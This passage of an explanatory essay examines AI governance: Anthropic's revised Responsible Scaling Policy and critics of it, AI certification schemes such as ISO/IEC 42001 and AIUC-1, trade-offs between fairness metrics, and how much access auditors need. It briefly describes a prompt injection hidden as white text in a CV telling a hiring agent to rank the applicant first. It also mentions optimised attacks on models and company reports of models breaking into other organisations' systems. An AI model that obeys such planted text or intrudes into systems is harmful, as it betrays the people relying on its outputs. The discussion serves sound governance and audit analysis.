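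Companies publish little about whether their trust and safety teams have adequate resources or authority. Empowering these teams was one of the promises companies made to the White House, and Wang and colleagues gave a point to any company that named such a team and showed that it had either. OpenAI had the highest total score but didn't get this point. Only Google and Inflection did, because they had made safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and authorised the teams to block malicious users.

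Anthropic has since published more than most companies about who makes its safety decisions. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal reviewers comment on each assessment of catastrophic risk, but the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether it is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that rivals' systems would create much of the risk anyway. Ordinary staff can read the full risk reports and report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation, but the policy gives them no power to stop a release.

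Staff who lose such arguments can resign and speak publicly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported his view that both companies care more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Coxon is one person and may not be typical, but he saw both companies from the inside.

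### Anthropic's commitment to pause

The best-documented example of a company loosening its own rules is also from Anthropic. In September 2023, it became the first company to publish a framework for catastrophic AI risks. The framework required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards ready if a model became capable of, for example, helping people produce biological weapons. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures can't keep up.

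Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were inconclusive, and more powerful models tend to be available by the time such studies end. This is a serious problem for Rasmussen's remedy, because Anthropic couldn't show its staff where the limit was.

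Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a threshold, governments and other companies would agree to act together. Instead, governments moved slowly and prioritised competitiveness and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible".

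In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". In a TIME interview quoted by Semafor, an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

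Anthropic did not lower its existing protections. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over every rival, or if all its leading rivals can show that they have contained catastrophic risks and it hasn't yet matched them, but it often has to judge for itself whether those conditions hold. It moved protection against theft by states from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also added a public roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months.

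In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they disliked the change at first but then warmed to it. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also report an argument that the old rules discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. Vaughan would probably have recognised that danger. Williams and Freund still worry that Anthropic largely assesses itself under the new system, and that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

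The February change followed smaller ones. Originally, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions to keep up with a rival only in an "extreme emergency". In the second version, from October 2024, Williams and Freund note that it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's list of changes shows that this version also doubled one of the limits on how long the company could go between comprehensive assessments, from three months of accumulated improvements to six. It also downgraded a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. Reaching that threshold had automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but now triggered only more evaluation and preparation.

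This looks a lot like Rasmussen's migration toward the boundary. But Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are convincing. For instance, it thought the original schedule made teams prioritize frequent tests over more thorough ones. Some changes also made the policy stricter. The October 2024 version added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and the 2026 version extended risk reports to some models that only Anthropic staff use.

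According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), expert reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. These reviewers graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's safety index, which also describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. People disagree about whether AI companies should work with the military, so that reversal isn't necessarily a drift toward harm. But four competitors relaxed the same rule within about two years, so it seems unlikely that each did so for purely internal reasons.

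The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised and released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI even as it warns that such AI could escape human control, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

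*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24. They range from the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, to Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants to speed it up. This breadth shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but the signatures aren't evidence about its motives. A few signatories also run or work for other AI companies.

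The word "quietly" also doesn't fit the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained at length. It better fits the earlier exception for rivals. That exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the pause was binding.

### The case for voluntary governance

Companies can write rules much faster than legislatures. Rasmussen reported that American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, which is longer than chatbots have been in wide use. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and California, New York and the EU later drew on these frameworks when they made similar requirements law. Without them, lawmakers would have had much less to work from.

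Companies also know their own systems best. Rasmussen described an American workplace safety law that requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards but leaves the details to them, because they know the local conditions. In his account, the law substantially improved regulators' ability to protect workers, though he noted public concerns that such laws are too loose and hard to enforce. The law was backed by the threat of legal action, which purely voluntary rules lack.

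There is decent evidence that voluntary rules can change what a company does. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched these filters on for relevant models in May 2025. This is the company's own assessment, but the filters exist, and some competitors have introduced similar ones. Companies have also volunteered damaging information about themselves, including reports by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

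However, a company can remove a voluntary safeguard as quickly as it can add one. In Rasmussen's terms, voluntary governance is a counter-pressure, and it works for as long as someone inside the company keeps arguing for safeguards and has enough support to prevail.

### Learning, competition or bad faith?

A company may weaken a promise because it has learned that the promise was a bad one, because it is giving in to competition, or because it never meant to keep it. The public announcement could look much the same in each case.

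| Explanation | What it predicts | What an outsider would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The company would have made the change even without rivals, and some of its revisions make the rules stricter | Test results and internal discussions from before the change, including stricter options that the company rejected |
| Competition | The rules weaken as rivals catch up, and tighten again if the company gets ahead or its rivals accept the same rules | Release schedules, board papers about rivals, and what the company does when the conditions for a delay are met |
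| Bad faith | The company never prepared to keep the promise, or tells different audiences different things | Plans and budgets from the time of the promise, and what the company told investors, staff and lawmakers |

Learning explains only part of Anthropic's change. The company seems to have found that its thresholds were hard to apply, but that explains why it rewrote them much better than why it dropped the pause. Being unable to tell whether a model is dangerous seems like a reason for more caution, and Anthropic itself responded to such doubts by switching on stricter safeguards early.

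Competition explains the pause better, and Anthropic openly gives it as a reason. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026), who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that anyone who builds a dangerous technology because they can't stop the race has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances. Williams and Freund, who are much friendlier to Anthropic, similarly think its own logic should lead it to push harder for regulation. An outsider could test the company's sincerity by comparing what it tells lawmakers in private with what it says in public. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety claims Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. If the records supported that claim, the competition defence would look much weaker.

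The case for bad faith is the weakest of the three on the public evidence. The footnote and the uncorrected impression support it. But Anthropic says it could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily. Doing so would have attracted far less criticism than openly dropping the pause. Anthropic may also have wanted to drop the promise before it had to break it, which would have looked worse.

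Even insiders can find it hard to tell whether a company is responding to what it has learned or to competition. The engineers and managers Vaughan studied drew the wrong lesson from each successful flight, and a team under pressure to release a model may sincerely believe it has found the evidence it needs. The timing of doubts about a threshold can help distinguish the two. If the doubts appear in the records long before any model came close to the threshold, the company was probably learning, but if they first appear a few weeks before a planned release, competition is a more likely explanation.

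Outside reviewers don't necessarily look at records like these. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could weaken the policy every year and still pass.

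## What do existing AI certificates attest, and what do they leave out?

To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, auditors check that it manages AI in an orderly way. They leave most decisions about what is acceptable to the company. Other schemes examine products, and one repeats its tests every three months. A buyer who sees only the word "certified" can't tell which of these checks took place.

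| Scheme | What it certifies | What the criteria cover | Main evidence | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI | Policies, responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal checks | Documents, records, interviews | A certification body |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | An AI product, service or system | Transparency, accountability, bias, privacy | Documents, logs, features such as an opt-out | An assessor authorised by IEEE |
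| Digital Trust Label | A digital service, with or without AI | Security, data protection, reliability, fair interaction with users | An audit against a catalogue of criteria | An external auditor |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent (software that takes actions by itself) | Privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, harm to society | Documents, code, logs, simulated attacks | An audit firm, with AIUC running the technical tests |

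### The company: ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. Fini, a vendor of AI agents, describes this as a documented management system with controls for risk and for each stage of a system's life. An auditor reads the documents, samples the records, and interviews staff.

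Suppose the vendor of the hiring tool applies. It decides to measure the gap between the shares of men and women that the tool shortlists, and to act whenever the gap exceeds 15 percentage points. The auditor can check that the vendor ran the tests, kept the results and acted when it said it would. But the standard contains no figure for an acceptable gap, so a vendor that chose 3 points and one that chose 15 can receive identical certificates. A good auditor might still question a plainly absurd limit. The standard omits detailed limits so that organizations as different as a hospital and a bank can both use it.

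The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit in each of the two years between full audits. The public can usually see who holds it, who issued it and what part of the business it covers, which may be a single product line. The audit report stays with the company. In July, ISO (2025) published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with extra requirements for the firms that issue these certificates.

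Some companies already had the certificate by then, including Anthropic, which announced in January 2025 that it had obtained it. Thirteen months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. That did not necessarily threaten the certificate, because a company that revises its policy through the proper channels, records its reasons and reassesses the risks is doing what a management-system standard requires. The certificate therefore offers some protection against a company that neglects its procedures, but very little against one that follows them to loosen its safeguards.

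### The product: IEEE CertifAIEd

IEEE, the engineers' association, has separate sets of criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. It has published the first of three levels of its transparency criteria, which is enough to trace how transparency is turned into a score.

A group of volunteers, including lawyers, computer scientists and auditors, broke transparency down into six goals that support it and three tendencies that work against it, such as a company's wish to protect trade secrets. One of the six goals is that people should know when they are dealing with an AI. The assessment then works like this:

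1. The value is transparency.
2. The goal is that users are aware when they are interacting with an AI that a reasonable person might mistake for a human.
3. The organisation has to meet three requirements. It must tell users what kind of system they are dealing with, including whether it contains AI. It must let them opt out. It must also let them challenge a decision "effectively and efficiently". All three are mandatory, even for low-impact systems.
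4. The organisation shows the assessor five kinds of evidence: reasonable information for users, a place where they see it beforehand (the terms and conditions or a pop-up box, for example), a way for them to acknowledge it, an opt-out such as speaking to a human, and a way to challenge decisions.
5. The assessor notes any critical findings and gives a score from 1 to 5. A 3, "meets baseline requirements", is usually enough to pass, but riskier elements may need more.

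The hiring tool's vendor could mention automated ranking in its terms and conditions, add a checkbox, let applicants ask for a human reader, and set up an email address for complaints. The vendor would then have something to show under every heading. Whether that deserves a 2 or a 3 depends on what the assessor considers reasonable.

None of the five items measures whether applicants knew that software was ranking them. An assessor could ask a sample of applicants, but the published criteria don't require it. Although the goal concerns what users know, the evidence covers only what the company offered to tell them, and a user can tick a box without reading the text beside it. The specification also doesn't define "end user", so if the recruiter counts as the user of a hiring tool, the vendor may not have to tell candidates anything.

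A few of the other criteria are weaker. One requires organisations to "avoid bias and discrimination" in a system's design, but the evidence listed for it consists of items such as consent documents, notices, opt-outs and information about major shareholders, none of which would reveal bias. IEEE has separate criteria for bias, so a buyer would need to know which set the assessor used. Another item of evidence is the absence of court cases about the product's transparency, which a newly launched product can provide whether or not it is transparent.

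The assessor begins by estimating how much harm the system could do. A low-impact system has to meet the smallest set of requirements, and one that could damage people's health, safety or welfare has to meet all of them. IEEE authorises individual assessors for two years at a time. It also states that the transparency specification is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD", meaning it isn't a consensus document like the association's technical standards. IEEE does not warrant that the specification's contents are accurate or effective.

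### The consumer label

The Digital Trust Label is for people who apply for jobs or use a banking app, most of whom will never read an audit scheme's criteria. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a nonprofit foundation in Geneva, developed it with the university EPFL, and according to the OECD's *Digital Trust Label*, companies, an audit firm, consumer organisations and the wider public also contributed. An external auditor checks a service against the label's criteria, and the service can then display the label. The label's promoters wrote the OECD entry, and the OECD does not vet it.

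Of the schemes they studied, Papakonstantinou and colleagues consider only this one to have a recognised mark for consumers and documented value in procurement. The OECD entry lists no use cases, though this may only mean that nobody has submitted one.

A label also leaves out how well a service did in each area. A job candidate who saw one on an application form would learn that the service had passed an audit covering security, data protection, reliability and fair interaction with users, but not whether it had excelled at protecting her CV and only just passed on the rest.

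### The agent: AIUC-1

AI agents create some risks that a management-system audit would barely cover. If the hiring tool were an agent that read CVs and booked interviews, an applicant could hide a line of white text in her CV telling the agent to rank her first. This is a **prompt injection**, an instruction planted in material that an AI reads. In 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup whose founders include former Anthropic staff, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

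Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, counts 51 requirements in the certification standard. Each needs a written policy, a technical implementation, an operating process and outside red-teaming every quarter. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that became a fully accredited assessor for the standard in November, says that auditors must review an agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts.

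AIUC-1 certification typically takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1* (2026) by Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards and helps to close them. It then tests the agent for problems such as invented answers, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. The audit firm then evaluates the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

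An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for 12 months, but only if the AI agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Certified companies can show the mark on a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

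The number of tests varies a lot. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 on an agent that interviews its staff to collect their expertise. ElevenLabs, which makes voice AI, reports 5,835 across 14 risk categories. These totals are hard to interpret without seeing the tests, because a thousand slight variations on one attack might find fewer vulnerabilities than fifty different attacks. Testing found no critical or major vulnerabilities in KPMG's agent, but Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI at the firm, told CFO Dive that the certificate is "evidence of rigor" and doesn't provide immunity from risks.

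Uptake seems to be growing from a small base. Holders named by KPMG include Fin, the legal AI company Harvey, and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. Many holders announce that they are the first of their kind to be certified, which would be less common if the scheme had issued thousands of certificates. Lovable says it is the first coding agent platform, ElevenLabs the first voice AI company, and KPMG the first Big Four accounting firm. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine announced on November 18 that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform".

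That could change quickly. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the professional body for American accountants announced a joint offering with AIUC in October. The offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customers' data. Many large buyers already require SOC 2. The joint offering is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

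### What an AIUC-1 certificate misses

The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so vendors decide which of their agents to certify, with which tools and data. The hiring tool's vendor might certify the agent that books interviews, leave out the one that ranks candidates, and advertise itself as certified. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers can mistake narrow findings for a broad endorsement. She runs an audit firm, so the warning partly promotes careful auditors, but it is fair. Marketing makes the mistake more likely. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* says an AIUC-1 certificate demonstrates that "an organization takes AI governance seriously", although the scheme assesses a particular agent.

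The parts of the standard closest to ethics may get the least testing. Zeltser tells buyers to look closely at the sections on safety and society, because they involve judgement and some of their requirements can be met with documents alone. This seems to conflict with Stan's account, in which red-teaming backs every requirement. A buyer can find out which account is right for a given agent by asking to see the tests.

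Fairness isn't one of the six headings. A test for harmful outputs could catch an agent that writes prejudiced remarks, but it could miss a hiring agent that ranks women lower for years without writing anything offensive, because finding that bias requires comparing the agent's decisions about many people.

AIUC also has an unusual number of roles. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when debt issuers paid the agencies that rated their debt and the ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money because their own insurance business would bear the losses. Stan finds this more convincing than a voluntary code of conduct, because someone has to be willing to pay if the safeguards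 fail.

The reply is a good one for harms that lead to claims. A customer whose agent leaks confidential files will notice and want compensation, but the candidate whom the software ranked unfairly will probably never find out, so her loss won't lead to a claim. Because the cover comes through Lloyd's of London, AIUC's incentive to certify carefully also depends on how much of each loss AIUC itself bears.

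### Ten instruments compared

Papakonstantinou and colleagues looked for gaps of this kind across the whole field. They chose ten instruments, aiming for variety rather than completeness, and rated each as strong, partial or none on several dimensions taken from the literature on conformity assessment and algorithm audits. The text of the paper promises eight dimensions, but the published table has seven:

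| Instrument | Rated strong | Rated partial | Rated none |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's recommendation and assessment tools | Measurement, credibility, legitimacy | Impact, assurance, lifecycle | Market signal |
| OECD principles and guidance | Credibility | Impact, measurement, assurance, lifecycle, legitimacy | Market signal |
| NIST risk management framework | Measurement, lifecycle, credibility | Impact, assurance, legitimacy | Market signal |
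| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Assurance, lifecycle, credibility | Impact, measurement, market signal, legitimacy | – |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assurance, lifecycle, credibility | Measurement, legitimacy | Impact, market signal |
| HELM Safety (a benchmark) | Measurement | Assurance, lifecycle, credibility | Impact, market signal, legitimacy |
| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | Measurement, credibility | Impact, assurance, lifecycle, market signal, legitimacy | – |
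| IEEE CertifAIEd | Measurement, assurance, credibility | Impact, lifecycle, market signal, legitimacy | – |
| Digital Trust Label | Measurement, assurance, market signal, credibility | Impact, lifecycle, legitimacy | – |
| Companies' own toolkits | Measurement | Impact, lifecycle, credibility | Assurance, market signal, legitimacy |

Most of the ten instruments do well on measurement and credibility. Only the Digital Trust Label gets a strong rating for its market signal, and none gets a strong rating for impact, because none requires evidence that a system benefits anyone. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the EU's high-risk rules and the NIST framework at once and still sell a product of no measurable use.

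They did the scoring themselves, from public documents, and the results suit their case for certification. Some ratings are debatable. They rate ISO/IEC 42001's market signal as "none", yet KPMG mentions its certificate in a press release and Zeltser tells buyers of AI agents to check whether a vendor has one. The rating makes sense only if a market signal has to let ordinary people compare products. The sample also omits AIUC-1, whose reliability tests come a little closer to measuring whether a product works.

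The finding about benefit is more trustworthy than the individual ratings because a critic could easily refute it if it were wrong, by pointing to a requirement about benefit in any one of the ten documents. IEEE's published transparency criteria, at least, contain no such requirement.

### Can an ethical value have a pass mark?

Some requirements convert easily into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an application form mentions that software ranks candidates. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that drafts audit criteria with the help of volunteers, words its criteria so that an auditor can only answer pass or fail. Two auditors are more likely to agree on such a question than on whether a notice deserves a 2 or a 3. But the easiest questions to answer often test the value behind a requirement only indirectly. An auditor can confirm that a notice appears before the form, for example, without learning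 whether anybody understood it.

Fairness is a harder problem because people who agree that a system should be fair can disagree about what to measure. For example, the hiring tool might process 100 applicants from each of two groups, where 50 applicants in group A and 20 in group B would be good at the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 50 | 80 |
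| Suitable and shortlisted | 30 | 12 |
| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 10 | 4 |
| Precision (share of the shortlisted who are suitable) | 30 ÷ 40 = 75% | 12 ÷ 16 = 75% |
| Detection (share of the suitable who are shortlisted) | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% |
| False-positive rate (share of the unsuitable who are shortlisted) | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |

An employer might call this tool fair, since a place on the shortlist means the same thing for both groups. A suitable applicant might agree, since their chance is 60% in either group. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B, which in hiring is undeserved luck. If the software were picking people to investigate for fraud, the same figures would mean innocent members of group A were investigated four times as often as those in group B.

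Better engineering can't remove the conflict unless it makes the tool almost perfect. Call the suitable share of a group *b*, detection *d* and precision *q*. Among *n* applicants, the tool shortlists *dbn* suitable people. Since these make up a share *q* of the shortlist, it also contains *dbn*(1 − *q*)/*q* unsuitable people. Dividing by the total number of unsuitable applicants, (1 − *b*)*n*, gives:

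false-positive rate = *d* × (1 − *q*)/*q* × *b*/(1 − *b*)

With *d* at 60% and *q* at 75%, the first two terms multiply to 0.2 for both groups. The last term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so their false-positive rates are 20% and 5%. If precision and detection are equal across the groups, these rates can match only when the groups have the same share of suitable people, when the tool never shortlists an unsuitable person, or when it never shortlists a suitable one.

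Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had reached a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: a score of 70% means a 70% chance in every group, people who turn out positive have the same average score in every group, and people who turn out negative also have the same average score in every group. They proved that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the outcome is equally common in every group.

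So a certifier who insists on equal false-positive rates has to give up something else:

- The tool could shortlist 16 unsuitable applicants from group B, which brings its rate up to 20%. With detection unchanged, group B's precision would fall from 75% to 43%, and employers might start to distrust shortlisted people from that group.
- The tool could become much stricter with group A, which brings its rate down to 5%. With precision unchanged, it would find only 15% of group A's suitable applicants instead of 60%.

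Another measure compares how often the tool shortlists each group, regardless of suitability. The tool shortlists 40% of group A and 16% of group B, so group B's rate is 0.4 times group A's. New York's bias audits compare rates this way, and American federal hiring guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. With the same data, one honest certifier could therefore pass this tool for equal precision and detection while another failed it for unequal shortlisting.

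Both would rely on a judgement about who is suitable. If that judgement comes from the ratings of past managers who undervalued group B, the true figure may be 35 instead of 20, and the tool has learned their mistake. Equal precision and detection would then show only that the tool reproduces the managers' biased ratings equally well for each group.

Fairness can still be certified. A requirement such as "detection rates must be within five percentage points" is testable, but someone has to choose it first, and the best choice probably depends on the use. Missing suitable people seems the worst error in hiring, whereas accusing innocent people seems the worst in fraud detection. If a certificate attests only that a tool is "fair", the people affected can't tell from it which requirement was chosen.

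### Does the minimum become the maximum?

Once a pass mark exists, companies may do just enough to reach it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues call this the "floor-as-ceiling paradox", in which the minimum standard a tool enforces becomes the goal and nobody asks whether a system is worth its risks.

The earlier example of the market for lemons shows how this could happen. A careful product was worth 100 to buyers and cost 90 to make. Suppose a firm could spend another 10 to make an outstanding product worth 120. With a single certificate, buyers can't tell the outstanding product from the careful one, so both sell for 100. The firm's profit, before the certifier's fee, falls from 10 to zero. With a second, higher certificate, it could charge 120 and make 20.

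Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose tiered certification for AI, modeled on LEED, the rating system for green buildings. LEED has four levels, and a building earns points in categories such as energy, water and materials without having to be perfect in any of them. In the AI version, the lowest tier would use evidence that responsible companies already produce, and higher tiers would require progressively better evidence of benefit.

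Scoring by points is riskier in ethics than in construction. Nobody is wronged if a building makes up for taps that use a lot of water with good insulation, but a hiring tool shouldn't be able to make up for discrimination with excellent documentation. Tiers need a firm minimum for each value, with points awarded only above it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want a risk floor beneath their tiers but leave the details open.

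The existing schemes do little to reward firms that exceed the minimum requirements. IEEE sets its three levels by how dangerous a system is, not by how well it performs. Its scores of 4 and 5 could act as tiers, but only if buyers can see them. AIUC instead raises the minimum itself. According to Sensiba, it updates its standard every quarter, so vendors have to keep improving, though they gain nothing by staying ahead of the standard.

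It is unclear how often a minimum standard becomes the most that companies do. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that this happens but don't measure it. The biggest developers' middling transparency scores are roughly what we would expect if they are right. But many companies still fall below any reasonable minimum, such as those that were late in publishing the safety frameworks they had promised under the Seoul commitments. For preventing harm, bringing those companies up to a minimum seems more urgent than rewarding the leaders. Tiers matter more for promoting benefit, where no minimum exists yet.

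### Who should set the criteria?

The people who write a standard tend to cover the problems they know. AIUC developed its standard with a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from big companies, and the result covers leaks, attacks and unauthorised actions in detail. Security leaders are the right people to ask about these dangers, but they represent the buyers of AI agents, and the people the agents make decisions about have different worries. The Swiss label, which had input from consumer organisations, includes fair interaction with users among its main headings.

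Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments and found that the people most affected by AI had the least say in all of them. The only partial exception was UNESCO's method for assessing ethical impact, which involves the public but didn't turn the public's views into measures that a certifier could use. The researchers want affected communities to help define what counts as a benefit. This is sensible but difficult, because job applicants, for example, have no obvious representative, and different groups of applicants may want opposite things.

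Experts can settle many questions without governments. How many attacks an agent should withstand is mainly a technical question, and applicants and employers both lose if someone can hijack a hiring tool with instructions hidden in white text. Choosing which measure of equality the tool must meet is different, because every choice makes some people worse off. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's argument that governments should decide what certification is for seems strongest here. A standards committee has no authority to decide that suitable applicants from group A should lose out so that false-positive rates can match.

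Governments can make such choices, as New York did with selection rates, but their laws often require a system to be fair without specifying how to measure fairness. The certifier then has to choose, and should at least state its choice on the certificate. For the hiring tool, the certificate might read "equal detection rates, within five points, judged against managers' ratings". A rejected candidate could then see what kind of fairness the certifier tested and whose opinion of suitability it relied on.

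## What could an auditor verify, and with what access?

How much an auditor can verify depends on the claim and on what the company lets the auditor see. To certify that the hiring tool has "equal detection rates, within five points," an auditor has to obtain enough applications and measure the rates. The auditor could much more easily confirm that the vendor has a fairness policy, but could never confirm that the tool will treat every future applicant fairly.

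### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | Evidence an auditor needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document exists | The vendor has a fairness policy | The policy, its date and who approved it | Nobody follows it |
| The company followed a process | The vendor ran a bias test before every release | Release records, test logs, interviews with staff | The test was a poor one |
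| The system meets a measured threshold | Detection rates for two groups differ by at most five points | The system, suitable test data, an agreed way to measure | Real applicants differ from the test data |
| The system will not cause serious harm in use | No suitable applicant loses a job because of bias | Tests, attacks, study of the system's internals, safeguards, records of real use | Something nobody thought to look for |

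An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a policy exists, but that is weak evidence that anybody follows it.

To check a process, the auditor needs records that staff made at the time. If nobody kept the results of a test, for example, the auditor can't verify it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as whether outsiders can systematically check a system against set standards. A system can be auditable even if nobody fully understands how it reaches its decisions, as long as the company keeps documents, logs and records of where its data came from. Many companies don't keep these, and developers often regard the work as slow and optional.

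An auditor who checks only a sample of the records can also miss skipped tests. Suppose the vendor released 40 updates last year and skipped the bias test for four of them. An auditor who checks ten releases at random has a 30% chance of missing all four. The auditor should check all 40 in this case, but a large company may have too many records to check them all.

Checking a measured threshold can take thousands of applications. Suppose the tool finds about 60% of the suitable applicants in each group. For the 95% confidence interval on the gap between groups to stay within five points, the auditor needs about 740 suitable applicants from each group if the measured gap is exactly zero, and about 2,050 if it is two points. If only a fifth of group B's applicants are suitable, as in the earlier example, the second case requires more than 10,000 applications from group B, which a small vendor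 may never have received.

No audit can prove that a system won't cause serious harm, because that claim covers every future use, including uses nobody has thought of yet. An auditor can support narrower claims, such as that a certain kind of failure is rare or that a safeguard would catch it, but even these usually require more access than just being able to try the system out.

### What an auditor can learn from outside

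In early 2024, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out which kinds of access allow which tests:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Standard tests and hand-made attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | Attacks that use this information as a guide |
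| White-box | The weights, the model's internal activity and the ability to retrain it | Stronger automated attacks, study of how the model works, searches for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, deployment details, results of internal tests | Checks on the company's methods, and better-aimed tests |

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside audits of the leading private models had, as far as the public knew, relied mostly on black-box access. The paper gave several reasons why this wasn't enough. A system has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. When auditors ask a language model to explain a decision, its explanation often doesn't match how it made the decision.

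Auditors with only black-box access also can't examine the parts of a system separately. The hiring tool might contain a model that ranks women too low and a later step that moves some of them back up the list. A black-box audit would find balanced shortlists. If an employer turned off the later step, the shortlists would become biased.

Some people who work on audits think black-box testing deserves more credit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. It also works on any type of AI and carries less risk than deeper access. In *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe, who does such audits professionally, dismisses the paper by Casper and colleagues as academics' commentary on work that mostly happens outside academia.

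The two sides seem to have different systems in mind. An auditor mainly needs many realistic applications to find out whether a hiring tool shortlists suitable women as often as suitable men, and access to the weights would add little. Black-box tests are much worse at finding failures that are rare or that somebody is hiding.

### What the model's internals add

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output. A program can then move step by step toward an input that makes the system fail, instead of trying inputs at random. Some of the resulting attacks look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to think of. These methods matter even for a model whose weights are secret. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on openly available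 models and then trying them on the private ones.

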